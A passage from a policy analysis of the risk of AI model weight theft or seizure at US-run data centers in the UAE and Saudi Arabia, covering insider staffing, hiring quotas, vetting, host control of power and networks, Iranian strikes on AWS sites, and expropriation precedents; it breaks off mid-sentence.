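| Staff | What they can reach | Likely employer at a US-operated hall in a local building |
|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Walls, ceilings and cable routes, before the chips arrive | Local contractors |
| Facility technicians | Power and cooling equipment, and sometimes the data hall | Landlord |
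| Guards | Doors, cameras and visitor records | Landlord or a security company |
| Hands-on hardware staff | Servers, drives, boards and cables | US operator or its contractor |
| Network engineers | Switches and cables, often with a login | US operator inside the hall, telecom company outside |
| Remote cloud administrators | The control plane, but nothing physical | US operator |
| Vendor repair teams | Opened machines and their firmware, during visits | Hardware makers or their local agents |

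Construction crews leave before the model weights arrive, but any devices they hide in the building remain. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure. A US operator that moves into a finished shell can search it for such devices, but will not have monitored its construction.

Contractors probably do much of the daily work. Khazna's operations team, at about 230 people for 30 data centers, has fewer than eight per site. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks:

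168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 4.2

Eight people could therefore cover fewer than two such posts. Large sites will have more staff than average, but guards, cleaners and many technicians are likely to work for other companies.

### Failed drives and boards

An administrator in Seattle can take a faulty server out of service, but someone at the data center has to remove the broken part. An AI chip's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but drives and small storage chips on the boards keep theirs. Those storage chips may hold settings or passwords.

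Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive unless the key leaks or someone has made a mistake, such as saving an unencrypted copy during a repair. Suppose a site has 1,400 racks with 100 drives each, and 1 percent of the drives fail each year:

1,400 × 100 × 0.01 = 1,400 drives a year, or about four a day

Disposal is thus routine work, and people get careless with routine work. A sound procedure might have four steps:

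1. A technician removes the drive while an escort watches, and both record its serial number.
2. If the drive still responds, they erase it.
3. They take it to a shredder inside the secure area and watch until it is destroyed.
4. Someone at another location compares the destruction record with the control plane's list of missing drives.

The control plane can show that a drive has been removed from a server, but not whether it was shredded or stolen. If the technician, the escort and the shredder operator all work for one local contractor, their three signatures give little more assurance than one. A US operator can reduce this risk by employing the escort directly. It should also decide in advance whether hardware makers may take failed parts away under warranty. The Gulf operators do not appear to have published their rules on these matters.

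### Emiratisation

Foreigners hold most private-sector jobs in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both governments use localization quotas to require companies to employ more citizens.

Emiratisation, the UAE's quota system, applies to skilled jobs at private companies with 50 or more workers. According to the UAE government's *Emiratis employment in private sector*, these companies must raise the Emirati share of such jobs by two percentage points a year. They should reach 10 percent by the end of 2026, and Gulf News' *UAE firms with 50 or more employees urged to meet Emiratisation targets* confirms that the final percentage point is due by December 31. Companies with 20 to 49 workers in 14 sectors had to employ one Emirati by the end of 2024 and a second by the end of 2025.

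Khaleej Times' *10% Emiratisation target* (2026) reports that 95 percent of companies met their targets for the first half of 2026. More than 190,000 Emiratis were working at nearly 32,000 private companies by July, an average of about six each.

A company that misses its hiring target pays a charge for each Emirati it is short. The charge started at AED 6,000 a month in 2023 and has risen by AED 1,000 a year. Ata reports in *Dh108,000 fine per unfilled job* that the charge for missed 2025 targets was AED 108,000 per person, or about $29,400. The Global Filipino Magazine's *June 30 is the last day for UAE businesses* gives a charge of AED 10,000 a month for 2026, but the government's page, dated January, does not list that figure.

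Companies in free zones, which have their own business authorities, are exempt from the quota. Yamalova (2026) explains in *Emiratization Not Applicable to Free Zone Companies* that the labor ministry behind the quota governs only companies on the "mainland", meaning outside these zones. It is not publicly known which employers at the UAE–US AI Campus will fall under the quota.

**Example: 200 skilled employees in Abu Dhabi**

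Suppose a US operator on the mainland employs 200 skilled staff. It needs 20 Emiratis, and can hire them in finance, purchasing or government relations, because the general quota leaves the choice of jobs to the employer. None of them has to enter the data hall. If the company hired no Emiratis at all, it would owe:

20 × AED 120,000 = AED 2.4 million a year, or about $650,000

That is a tiny sum for a data center that costs billions of dollars, though a company that depends on the UAE's goodwill would have other reasons to comply.

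The ministry could make the quota more specific, as it has for private healthcare. The healthcare jobs that count toward the quota must be split equally between general skilled roles and specialized healthcare roles, according to Erickson Immigration Group's *UAE Updates Emiratisation Rules for Private Healthcare*. Checks on the split begin in 2027. No similar rule appears to exist for data centers, but one would push employers to hire Emiratis as network engineers and hardware technicians.

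### Saudization

Saudi quotas affect data hall staffing more, because several apply to particular professions. A company can't meet those by hiring Saudis only for its front office.

Since June 30, 2026, Saudis must hold 30 percent of engineering jobs at companies in Saudi Arabia with five or more engineers, according to Erickson Immigration Group's *Saudi Arabia Raises Engineering Saudization Rate to 30%*. The rule covers 46 professions, including power generation and electronics engineering. The rate had been 25 percent since July 2024, under a decree explained in the labor ministry (HRSD)'s *Procedural Guide for The Decree on Engineering Profession Saudization 2024* (2024). The minimum pay for these jobs is now SR8,000 ($2,130) a month, according to Arab News' *Kingdom raises Saudization targets in key professions*.

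A separate quota for communications and IT jobs took effect in June 2021. It was set at 25 percent for establishments with five or more such workers, with an exception for small businesses, according to Argaam's *HRSD ministry says 25% Saudization in communications, IT sector starts today* (2021). The rate applies separately to engineers, to programmers and analysts, and to technical support staff, so extra Saudi programmers do not make up for a shortage of Saudis in technical support. Ajel News' *Over 30 IT professions set for Saudization* (2020) lists network engineers and network technicians among the jobs covered. People in these jobs may work beside the machines or have logins to network equipment.

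Operation and maintenance contracts with public bodies have even higher targets. Argaam's *HRSD Ministry releases 2nd edition of O&M localization guide in public entities* (2024) reports that Saudis should fill all supervisory posts and 40 percent of engineering and specialized posts. It is unclear whether the guide applies to a state-owned company such as Humain.

On top of these rules, a program called Nitaqat grades every private employer on its overall share of Saudi staff. The minimum share depends on the company's line of business (EY, *Saudi Arabia introduces next phase of Developed Nitaqat framework*, 2026). According to *Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat 2026 Update* (Interesse), the 2026 changes removed the middle "yellow" grade and made foreign employers more likely to fall into the lowest grade, red. Red-grade companies generally cannot get new work visas, so a US operator that hired too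 few Saudis could lose the right to bring in its own engineers.

Saudi Arabia's special economic zone for cloud computing may soften these requirements. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia’s Cloud Computing Special Economic Zone* says that cloud companies in the zone can build data centers anywhere in the kingdom and get flexible rules on foreign staff for five years. EnterpriseAM reports that the zone's 2026 regulations allow Saudization targets to reflect the supply of suitable workers. No target agreed for an Amazon or Microsoft site appears to be public.

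### US rules on nationality

In December 2024 Axios reported that Microsoft's US export license for its facility in the UAE required the company to keep out personnel from countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. The license is unpublished, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE is not known to contain a similar term.

Such a ban excludes some people whom Beijing could pressure, but it does not affect the host's influence over staff. Many technicians in the Gulf come from India, Pakistan or the Philippines. They would pass a test aimed at China but still need permission from the UAE or Saudi Arabia to live there.

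Under another US rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A similar rule applies abroad when a company shares the technology with someone from a third country. "Technology" here means information, such as a design document, needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so just seeing a server rack does not usually count.

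Deemed-export rules may limit which engineers can study a chip's design, but they protect weights poorly. Now that the separate export control on weights is gone, companies no longer appear to need a license on that ground to let a foreign engineer see them. Someone can also steal a drive containing the weights without understanding them.

**Why US security clearance does not fill the gap**

The US government grants security clearances to people who need classified information for government work. A laboratory's weights are normally a commercial secret, so it cannot obtain clearances just for the staff who guard them. Foreign citizens are generally ineligible, with narrow exceptions, and a company organized abroad cannot hold the US clearance that a contractor needs for classified work. Most of the people who could physically access the machines in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh are therefore outside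 the US clearance system.

A US operator's remote staff may not be American either. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. US "digital escorts" with clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge what they were doing. Microsoft said afterwards that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. An escort watching a vendor's technician replace a board in a Gulf data center could also lack the skill to judge the work.

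### What the draft SL5 standard asks of staff

Thiergart and colleagues try to imitate government clearance by private means. In their draft, they sort staff into five sensitivity levels (SenL) based on how close each job is to the weights and the systems that protect them.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
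| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel and approval of critical actions by two people |
| SenL-5 | Interviews with the employee and references | Special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a form modeled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for sensitive jobs, but the employer may check it only against sources that private companies can legally use. Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

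Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Under these rules, the landlord's cooling technician could not visit a pump inside the hall alone.

The draft's personnel rules contain no nationality requirement, though a separate document sets out the detailed criteria. A Saudi engineer could in principle reach the top level, but checking the engineer's background would be difficult. Police records in Riyadh come from the Saudi government, which is unlikely to tell a US employer that an applicant works for its intelligence service. The duty to report foreign contacts would also have to change for someone whose family and neighbors all count as foreign contacts.

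Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited, even in the United States, and may not be enough without government help. In the Gulf, the host government is best placed to help, but the laboratory may be worried about that government's influence.

### How a host can pressure employees

A foreign worker's right to live in the UAE or Saudi Arabia usually depends on a job, and a spouse's and children's permits usually depend on the worker's. An official might therefore be able to get a favor from a technician just by hinting that the family's permits might not be renewed, especially if the children had grown up there. Some long-term visas do not require an employer, which gives employers less power over workers, but the state still issues them.

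Citizens cannot lose a residence permit, but they may have relatives in government jobs and usually have no other country to go to. Either government can also stop people from leaving. An American on a short posting is harder to pressure because their family may be back in the United States and an embassy may help, but local police can still detain the American.

There is no public evidence that either host state has used these powers to obtain model weights. An operator can reduce the exposure by sending staff without their families and rotating them every few months, but this is expensive and the site loses people who know its machines well. Limiting what one person can do alone is probably a better protection, because it works whatever the source of the pressure.

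### The Saudi agents at Twitter

The best-documented case of a Gulf state recruiting insiders at a US technology company took place in California. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors said he looked up information on critics of the Saudi government and received a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from the head of a senior royal's private office. A jury convicted him in 2022.

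The other, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen who helped keep the service running. According to prosecutors, he viewed data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although his job did not require it. Twitter's managers confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has not stood trial.

The case shows that a Gulf state was willing to recruit insiders at a US company's headquarters, at a price that was small for a government. Screening by nationality would not have been enough, because a ban on Saudi citizens would have stopped Alzabarah but not Abouammo. Restricting each employee to the data needed for the job might have stopped much of what both men did.

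The case is weaker evidence about model weights. Personal details from an account fit on a sheet of paper and are useful immediately, whereas a large model takes up a terabyte or more, and a well-run site limits who can copy it. The case also doesn't show that staff in a Gulf data center are more likely to steal than staff in San Francisco. If anything, it is a reason not to assume that a model is safe because its administrators are in the United States.

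### How far quotas and vetting conflict

In the UAE, hiring quotas for citizens hardly conflict with vetting rules at present. The 10 percent quota is low, free-zone companies are exempt, and employers can place Emiratis in jobs that don't involve access to the model weights. The conflict would grow if the government introduced a quota for particular data center jobs.

Saudi Arabia's profession quotas are more of a problem, because they can put Saudi citizens in jobs that a cautious laboratory would reserve for its most trusted staff. The quotas affect on-site staff much more than remote administrators, who work for a company abroad and do not count toward a Saudi employer's quota.

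**Example: 40 support technicians in Riyadh**

Suppose an operator employs 40 technical support staff in one of its halls. Under a 25 percent quota, ten must be Saudi. If the operator has vetted none of the ten to the top level, it could pair each with an escort from the other 30 and still have 20 people for other work. Under a 50 percent quota, it would need all 20 of the remaining staff as escorts, and under a higher quota it would not have enough.

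At its present level, the quota is therefore compatible with strict vetting, but it makes vetting slower and more expensive. It also adds less risk than it may seem to, because without it the operator would probably fill most of these posts with other foreigners, whose residence permits also depend on the Saudi state. If ten Indian technicians replaced ten Saudis, the state could still put pressure on them, though by different means.

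The companies do not appear to have published how many people may enter the halls at Stargate UAE, the Amazon–Humain AI Zone and Microsoft's Saudi region, who employs them or what citizenships they hold. A firmer judgment would need this information. The applicable hiring quota is also uncertain unless the employer is known, since a local contractor with 15 workers in Abu Dhabi would have no quota.

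## Land, power, network and perimeter: what the host controls around US-run halls

A US operator can vet everyone who enters its data hall and still depend on the host for almost everything outside it. The host's state bodies and state-linked companies supply the electricity, carry the network traffic, issue the visas and defend the airspace. Most of these powers let the host stop a US-run hall from operating but don't help it obtain the model weights inside.

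### The host's levers

The table lists who normally controls the land, power, network and perimeter. It is based on these bodies' usual duties because the leases and supply contracts for the Gulf sites are unpublished.

| Lever | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia | What the host can do | Can it yield weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and lease | G42 or a state body (inferred) | Varies by site | Block expansion, end a lease, lock out the tenant | Only from machines left behind |
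| Electricity | Ewec buys it; Taqa delivers it | Saudi Electricity Company | Shut down | No |
| Cooling water | Ewec and Taqa | National Water Company in most cities | Slow or shut down | No |
| Fiber and cable landings | e& and du | stc and other licensed firms | Cut, slow or record traffic | Only if the host also gets the key |
| Telecom licenses | Telecom regulator | Telecom regulator | Forbid a private or satellite link | No |
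| Visas and customs | Federal identity and customs authority | Interior ministry and customs authority | Delay staff and parts, inspect shipments | Indirectly, through altered parts |
| Outer fence | Landlord's guards | Landlord's guards | Observe and control entry | Indirectly, by letting people in |
| Police | Emirate and federal forces | Interior ministry and security services | Enter, search, detain | Possibly, from running machines or through staff |
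| Airspace | Armed forces and aviation authority | Armed forces and aviation authority | Stop flights | No |

A dispute over land could start with the host refusing a plot for the next building or delaying a permit for a new transformer, rather than with a lockout, while the existing hall keeps running. The host would lose little by doing this, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary bureaucracy.

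Cooling water gives the host a quicker way to stop a site, if the site depends on it. The racks circulate the same coolant through closed pipes, but the heat still has to leave the building. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules. If a 200 MW site got rid of all its heat this way, it would need:

200,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 = about 83 kilograms per second, or 7,200 tonnes a day

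Air-cooled machines need far less water but more electricity, which also comes from the state. Khazna does not appear to have published which cooling method its two new buildings will use.

The host's control over visas and customs takes effect more slowly. If the host stopped renewing US engineers' permits, local staff would gradually take over the physical work, though remote administrators could keep working. Customs officers can hold up replacement parts for weeks, and anyone who opens a crate could alter a board before it reaches the hall. Remote attestation should detect changed firmware, but it may miss a small recording device. A cautious operator would seal its shipments and test the parts on arrival.

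The host country's police have the most direct route to the machines. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and firms keep data in the Gulf under their own national laws. That legal status might make a police search unlawful, but the host would still control the road to the building and its electricity supply.

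### The network

Six submarine cable systems pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and two more are expected in 2027, according to a CNN analysis relayed by Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* ("Iran threatens the Gulf's data centers"). The UAE also has cable landings outside the Gulf, and most of Saudi Arabia's international capacity arrives on its Red Sea coast. Iran would therefore struggle to isolate either country by cutting the Hormuz cables alone. The host could cut off a single site much more easily by ordering a telecom company to disconnect it.

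Cable repairs would also depend partly on the host. The Emirati company e-Marine has five repair ships, though not all of them are in the Gulf at once. The Red Sea cables took months to repair after damage in 2024 and again in 2025.

A company that carries the site's traffic can't read properly encrypted weights or commands, but it can see when the site is busy and how much data leaves. A host that wants the weights gains more by cutting the line, because the machines keep running while US engineers can no longer erase them or watch the logs remotely.

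A satellite terminal could preserve some control, since even a slow connection can carry keys and shutdown commands. But the operator would normally need the host's regulator to license the terminal, and the host could jam the signal. A host that only wanted to stop the service would have no reason to interfere with the satellite link, so losing it and the main connection at once should be a strong warning.

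### The power chain in Abu Dhabi

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, of which data centers used about 3 TWh, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in The National. Stargate UAE's planned 1 GW, running at full load all year, would use almost three times as much as the country's data centers did in 2025:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

Most of the power chain is in the hands of the state or its companies.

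| Link | Who controls it | Known figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant at Al Dhafra | Taqa and Ewec | 1 GW, specifically for data centers; $980 million in financing |
| Solar and battery project | Masdar and Ewec | 5.2 GW of solar and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries, to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027; $6.1 billion |
| Transmission and distribution | Taqa's grid companies | Capacity reserved for the campus undisclosed |
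| Transformers and cooling on site | Khazna (inferred) | Two buildings of 100 MW each |
| Batteries and generators on site | Khazna (inferred) | Running time undisclosed |
| Racks | US operators | About 1,200 in the first stage (estimate) |

Together, the two named plants would supply 2 GW, or 40 percent of the full campus's power, if all their output went there. Existing gas plants and the Barakah nuclear plant also feed the grid. A US operator can't easily avoid the state utilities, because the UAE does not yet let companies sign their own purchase agreements with power producers. The National reports that the UAE can build so fast partly because the state can plan power plants, grid and demand together. This ability also gives the state control over nearly every stage of the supply.

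On-site backup would keep a US-run hall going for a while. Data centers commonly have batteries that last several minutes, long enough to start diesel generators, and fuel for one to three days. No comparable figure appears to be public for the Gulf campuses. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so at full load the first 200 MW would need:

200,000 kW × 0.25 liters × 24 hours = 1.2 million liters a day

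That is 40 road tankers carrying 30,000 liters each. The police could stop the tankers at the gate, and the landlord's technicians probably maintain the generators. The solar project's batteries could in theory run the first 200 MW for 95 hours (19,000 MWh ÷ 200 MW), but they are part of the state's power system, so they offer no protection if the state decides to cut power.

Local officials can also switch off backup generators directly. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that emergency crews turned off both the power and the generators at an AWS site in the UAE after a fire broke out there in March 2026. The crews had good reason, but the case suggests that a US operator can't count on its generators when the authorities want the power off.

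### Incirlik, July 2016

Turkey did something similar to US forces at Incirlik, an air base from which the United States was bombing the Islamic State. On July 16, 2016, the morning after an attempted coup, the government cut the base's commercial power and closed the airspace around it, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. The authorities also sealed off the base for several hours, according to WGBH (2017).

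The closed airspace stopped US strike missions until the next day. The power cut lasted until July 22 but did much less harm, because the base had generators. Incirlik Air Base later described how its communications squadron kept backup power running at relay stations around the base. A spokesman for the US-led campaign called the effect on the fighting "exceedingly minimal", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*.

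The United States could fly in fuel for the generators, although Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* noted that doing so indefinitely would be complicated. For a large data center it would be close to impossible. The 1.2 million liters in the earlier example weigh about 1,000 tonnes, and a C-17, the US military's large transport plane, carries at most about 77 tonnes:

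1,000 ÷ 77 = 13 flights a day, through airspace that the host controls

Incirlik is good evidence that a host, even a treaty ally, can interrupt a US operation without taking it over. Turkey seems to have acted because of its own emergency, not to pressure Washington. Its authorities detained General Bekir Ercan Van, a senior Turkish commander at the base, over the coup attempt. A Gulf government might likewise shut down a campus during a crisis unrelated to AI.

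The case is weaker evidence that a host will stay out of US-run halls. Van's arrest shows the Turkish state could act against its own personnel there, and the published accounts don't establish whether Turkish forces entered areas under US control. Those areas also had armed US troops, whereas a commercial data hall has a locked door and perhaps a few guards.

### Why a power cut is a poor way to get the weights

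A power cut clears the chips' memory, so the machines need the decryption key again when they restart. A laboratory that keeps the master key in the United States can refuse to unlock the drives, which leaves the host with only encrypted data.

A host that wanted a readable copy of the weights would have to keep the power and cooling on, and would need either people inside the hall who could attack a running machine or the cooperation of someone with a login. Operators can therefore set machines to shut down when both the outside connection fails and someone opens a hall door without authorization. Requiring both conditions should prevent most false alarms, but the shutdown must work without the landlord's systems.

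Denial is still a serious threat, even if it leaves the host with nothing. Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over US decisions if much of the US AI industry comes to depend on their sites, because moving elsewhere would be slow and expensive. A credible threat to disconnect a 1 GW cluster could win concessions even if the host never carried it out.

### Iran's attacks on data centers

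So far, the known damage to US-run facilities in the Gulf has come from Iran, which began its attacks after the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE directly; another strike close to an AWS site in Bahrain damages it |
| April | A second AWS zone in Bahrain fails, taking the whole region offline; an Iranian military video names Stargate UAE as a potential target |
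| July 18–24 | Iran strikes sites at Askar and Zallaq in Bahrain that hold AWS equipment |
| September 15 | AWS announces permanent losses in both countries |
| November 30 | Iran's security chief threatens US companies' data centers |

The March attacks defeated one of the cloud's main defenses against outages. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers that can back each other up. This protects well against a local fire or power failure, but the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, as the telecom research firm TeleGeography explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

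Iran attacked Askar on July 18 and 21 and Zallaq on July 22 and 24, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* ("Satellite images show Iran did destroy Amazon's data centers"), which relays work by Bloomberg and the conflict monitor ACLED. Despite the headline, an analyst could confirm only that there was damage, because the images were too coarse to show how much. The US government had also asked two American imaging companies to limit pictures of the region, which makes it harder for outsiders to check these sites.

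The Askar building belongs to Batelco, a Bahraini telecom company that hosts Amazon's equipment there. Local ownership did not protect the US tenant, whose presence may have drawn the attack. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Iran alleged it chose the sites because Amazon supports US military operations. Khazna's Jasmin said in August that all of his company's data centers had stayed in operation. US operation improves custody of the weights, but it may also make a site a more likely target.

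The April video included a map purportedly showing where Stargate UAE was being built. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack. The base's air defenses might help protect the campus, but weapons aimed at the base could also land nearby.

Hostilities have paused more than once since then. *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that a ceasefire halted the fighting in April, but the July strikes followed, then another exchange around the start of September. On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would attack US companies' data centers, including those under construction, if Washington resumed military action. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, a remark also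 quoted in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026).

His prediction of an American economic collapse seems exaggerated. Analysts who spoke to CNN expected serious disruption in the Gulf but little effect on the US economy, and TeleGeography's Jonathan Hjembo said the Middle East has only 3 percent of the world's commercial data centers. The threat to individual sites is credible, because Iran has already hit several.

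### What was lost, and what may have been exposed

In September AWS said it could not recover data and resources held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company's account of the original damage, which included broken structures, water from firefighting and interrupted power. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

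None of these accounts mentions anyone obtaining customers' data or model weights, or establishes whether any closed model was stored at the damaged sites. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS exhausted every option for restoring what customers had not moved, but this refers to lost access, not theft.

A laboratory that lost a site would suffer much less than a bank that kept its only records there, because the laboratory still has the original weights at home. It would lose computing time and perhaps some recent training work. A stolen copy of the weights is the greater danger, and a damaged building offers chances to take one. Firefighters and salvage crews need to enter quickly, the doors and cameras may not work, and a missing drive is hard to tell from a destroyed one.

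Encryption should protect weights on most of those drives. AWS does not appear to have published how it secured the wreckage or accounted for the drives, so the lack of reported exposure is fairly weak evidence that nothing left the sites.

### Hardening brings the host's forces closer

Commercial data centers usually have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but these are meant to stop intruders, as Fortune (2026) pointed out after the March strikes. Cloud companies don't normally operate missile interceptors, so a US company in Abu Dhabi relies on the UAE's forces for air defense, with whatever help the US military provides.

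The UAE has acknowledged that its sites need better protection. Its ambassador in Washington said in May that the government was reviewing data centers and energy facilities and would "harden what needs hardening", as Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports. In September people familiar with the plans described the likely changes to Reuters in more detail:

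- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling
- some data centers underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains

The first phase should also get some protection against air attack. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan for the rest, and no such plan appears to have been published by early December.

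Fattah and colleagues cite an estimate that perimeter walls, server protection and similar measures add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. On a $30 billion cluster, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels, and it does not appear to include air defenses. Brookings cautions that hardening may still fail against a long series of cheap drone attacks or attacks on the power supply.

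Air defenses affect custody mainly by placing the host's armed forces near the machines. Interceptor crews don't need to enter a data hall, but a commander responsible for defending the campus will want authority over roads, gates and evacuations. Jamming equipment could interfere with an operator's satellite link. An underground hall has fewer entrances, which makes it easier for the operator to watch and for the host to seal. If the hall shares a mountain with the host's military data, soldiers may control the only way in.

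**Example: a hall during a missile alert**

Suppose missile alerts force US staff and their escorts to leave a hall for six hours a week, while the landlord's technicians stay to run the cooling. The operator could shut the machines down remotely whenever its people leave. It would lose:

6 ÷ 168 hours = 3.6 percent of its computing time, plus the time needed to reload the models

The operator could leave the machines running behind locked doors and cameras instead of shutting them down. That would save computing time but leave readable weights in a building with no US employees. It would probably do this during a short alert, but during a long evacuation it would be safer to shut the machines down and withhold the keys.

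US troops could in principle guard a site, but they too would need the host's consent to be there, as they did at Incirlik. The US government would also have to decide how far it would go to defend a private company's computers.

### More sites, more fences

Spreading the campus across the country should limit the damage from any one attack. It also gives the host and the operator more places to guard. The original 10-square-mile site covers about 26 square kilometers. If it were a square, its fence would be about 20 kilometers long. Five square sites with the same total area would need:

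20.4 km × √5 = about 46 km of fence

Reuters gave no number of sites, so five is only an illustration. Each site would need its own guards, gates and emergency plans and, according to The National, its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling.

The links between sites add to the work. Connecting every pair of five sites directly would take ten links (5 × 4 ÷ 2), and a simple chain would take four. Telecom companies under the host's authority would probably carry the traffic. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would rule out direct links between the sites' weight enclaves. That would suit five sites that each run a finished model. Training one large model across them would be less efficient than at a single site, even with direct links, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

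A laboratory could reduce the added risk by placing its newest weights at only one or two of the sites and giving each site its own data key. Theft from one site would still be enough to lose the model, so copying it to all five for resilience would make its security depend on the weakest perimeter.

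## Seizure and nationalization: precedents and what a state would obtain

A host state that cuts the power to a US-run data center stops the service but does not take the tenant's property. It could also seize the site. International law allows expropriation on certain conditions, and states have seized oil companies, ports and factories. A data center differs from these because its most valuable contents can be copied.

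### What counts as expropriation

Expropriation is the taking of foreign-owned property by a state. UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a study by the UN's trade and development body, gives four conditions for it to be lawful:

- The taking serves a public purpose.
- It does not discriminate, for example against owners of one nationality.
- It follows due process of law.
- The owner receives compensation.

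A model treaty clause in *Expropriation*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, requires payment to be "prompt, adequate and effective". Nationalization usually means taking over a whole industry or even a whole economy.

A state expropriates property directly when it takes legal title or physically seizes the property, as Saudi Arabia would if its police permanently occupied a Microsoft data hall. Expropriation is indirect when the owner keeps the title but loses all or nearly all of the investment's value, or any real control over it. This would probably include a ministry permanently installing its own managers while leaving Microsoft as the owner.

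According to UNCTAD, a state does not normally owe compensation for genuine, proportionate and non-discriminatory regulation that protects the public, for example its safety, even if a company loses money. A host could therefore describe its entry into a data hall as a security inspection. A tribunal might later reject that explanation, but only after the inspection was over.

### Why compensation does not repair the loss of a secret

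Tribunals usually base compensation on the property's fair market value. This works reasonably well for a building. If a state takes a hall worth $3 billion and eventually pays $3 billion plus interest, the company can build another.

Copying the weights may not count as expropriation. The laboratory still owns the model, has its own copy and can keep selling access, so it has not suffered the near-total loss that UNCTAD describes. A tribunal might also ask whether the weights are an investment in their own right, and whether the host's law recognizes the laboratory's rights in them. The laboratory might have a stronger claim for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.

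The damage is also hard to price because it depends on who uses the copy. The laboratory might lose a few contracts if the host used the model only for its own ministries, but it could lose most of its lead if the host passed the model to a rival. The laboratory's claim would not cover any harm to US national security.

Besides awarding money, a tribunal can order a state to return a building or delete a file. The owner can see whether the state has returned the building, but nobody can verify that no other copy of the file exists.

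### Six earlier cases

| Case | Method | Outcome | Time to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, 1951 | A law transferred the oil industry to the state | A boycott crippled exports; after a coup in 1953, foreign companies returned to run the fields | About three and a half years |
| Saudi Arabia, Aramco, 1973–1980 | Negotiated purchase in stages | The state became sole owner; the US partners stayed on as advisers and buyers | Agreed stage by stage over seven years |
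| Djibouti, Doraleh container terminal, 2018 | The government canceled the concession held by Dubai's DP World and took over the terminal | London tribunals ruled mostly for DP World, but Djibouti kept the terminal | None known after more than eight years |
| Russia, leased aircraft, 2022 | The government let airlines re-register and keep foreign-owned planes | Most planes kept flying; owners recovered money through settlements and insurance | From 18 months to more than three years |
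| Russia, Danone and Carlsberg units, 2023 | A decree put both under temporary state management | Both companies sold their Russian businesses | About 10 and 17 months |
| Netherlands, Nexperia, 2025 | An emergency order and court measures removed the Chinese owner's control | The company split in practice; lawsuits continue | None after 14 months |

Iran took the wells and what was then the world's largest refinery, but the British staff left and most foreign buyers stayed away. Output fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 11 million in 1952. Under the 1954 settlement, Iran agreed to pay £25 million and let a foreign consortium run production.

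Saudi Arabia kept the Americans' expertise and business by buying Aramco in installments. Its stake reached 25 percent in 1973, 60 percent in 1974 and 100 percent in 1980. This is the most encouraging precedent for a US company in the Gulf, although it shows that a patient host government can gain full control without breaking a contract. A government that wanted a US-run data center could similarly buy out the operator or decline to renew its lease.

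Djibouti's Doraleh terminal was easier to take than an AI data center would be, because local workers could run the cranes and ships kept coming. DP World, which Dubai owns, won legal rulings but did not get the terminal back. The UAE therefore knows from experience that an arbitration award may achieve little against a government that already holds the property.

**Machines that need foreign parts**

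The closest precedent for seizing AI chips is Russia's retention of leased aircraft. Russian airlines held more than 400 foreign-owned planes, worth about $10 billion, when sanctions required the owners to end the leases. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support, but the airlines kept most of the planes in service by importing parts through other countries and stripping some aircraft to repair others.

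Chips would probably be easier to keep running, because an operator can use a chip until it fails without endangering passengers. Suppose 5 percent fail each year and the host cannot replace them. After three years:

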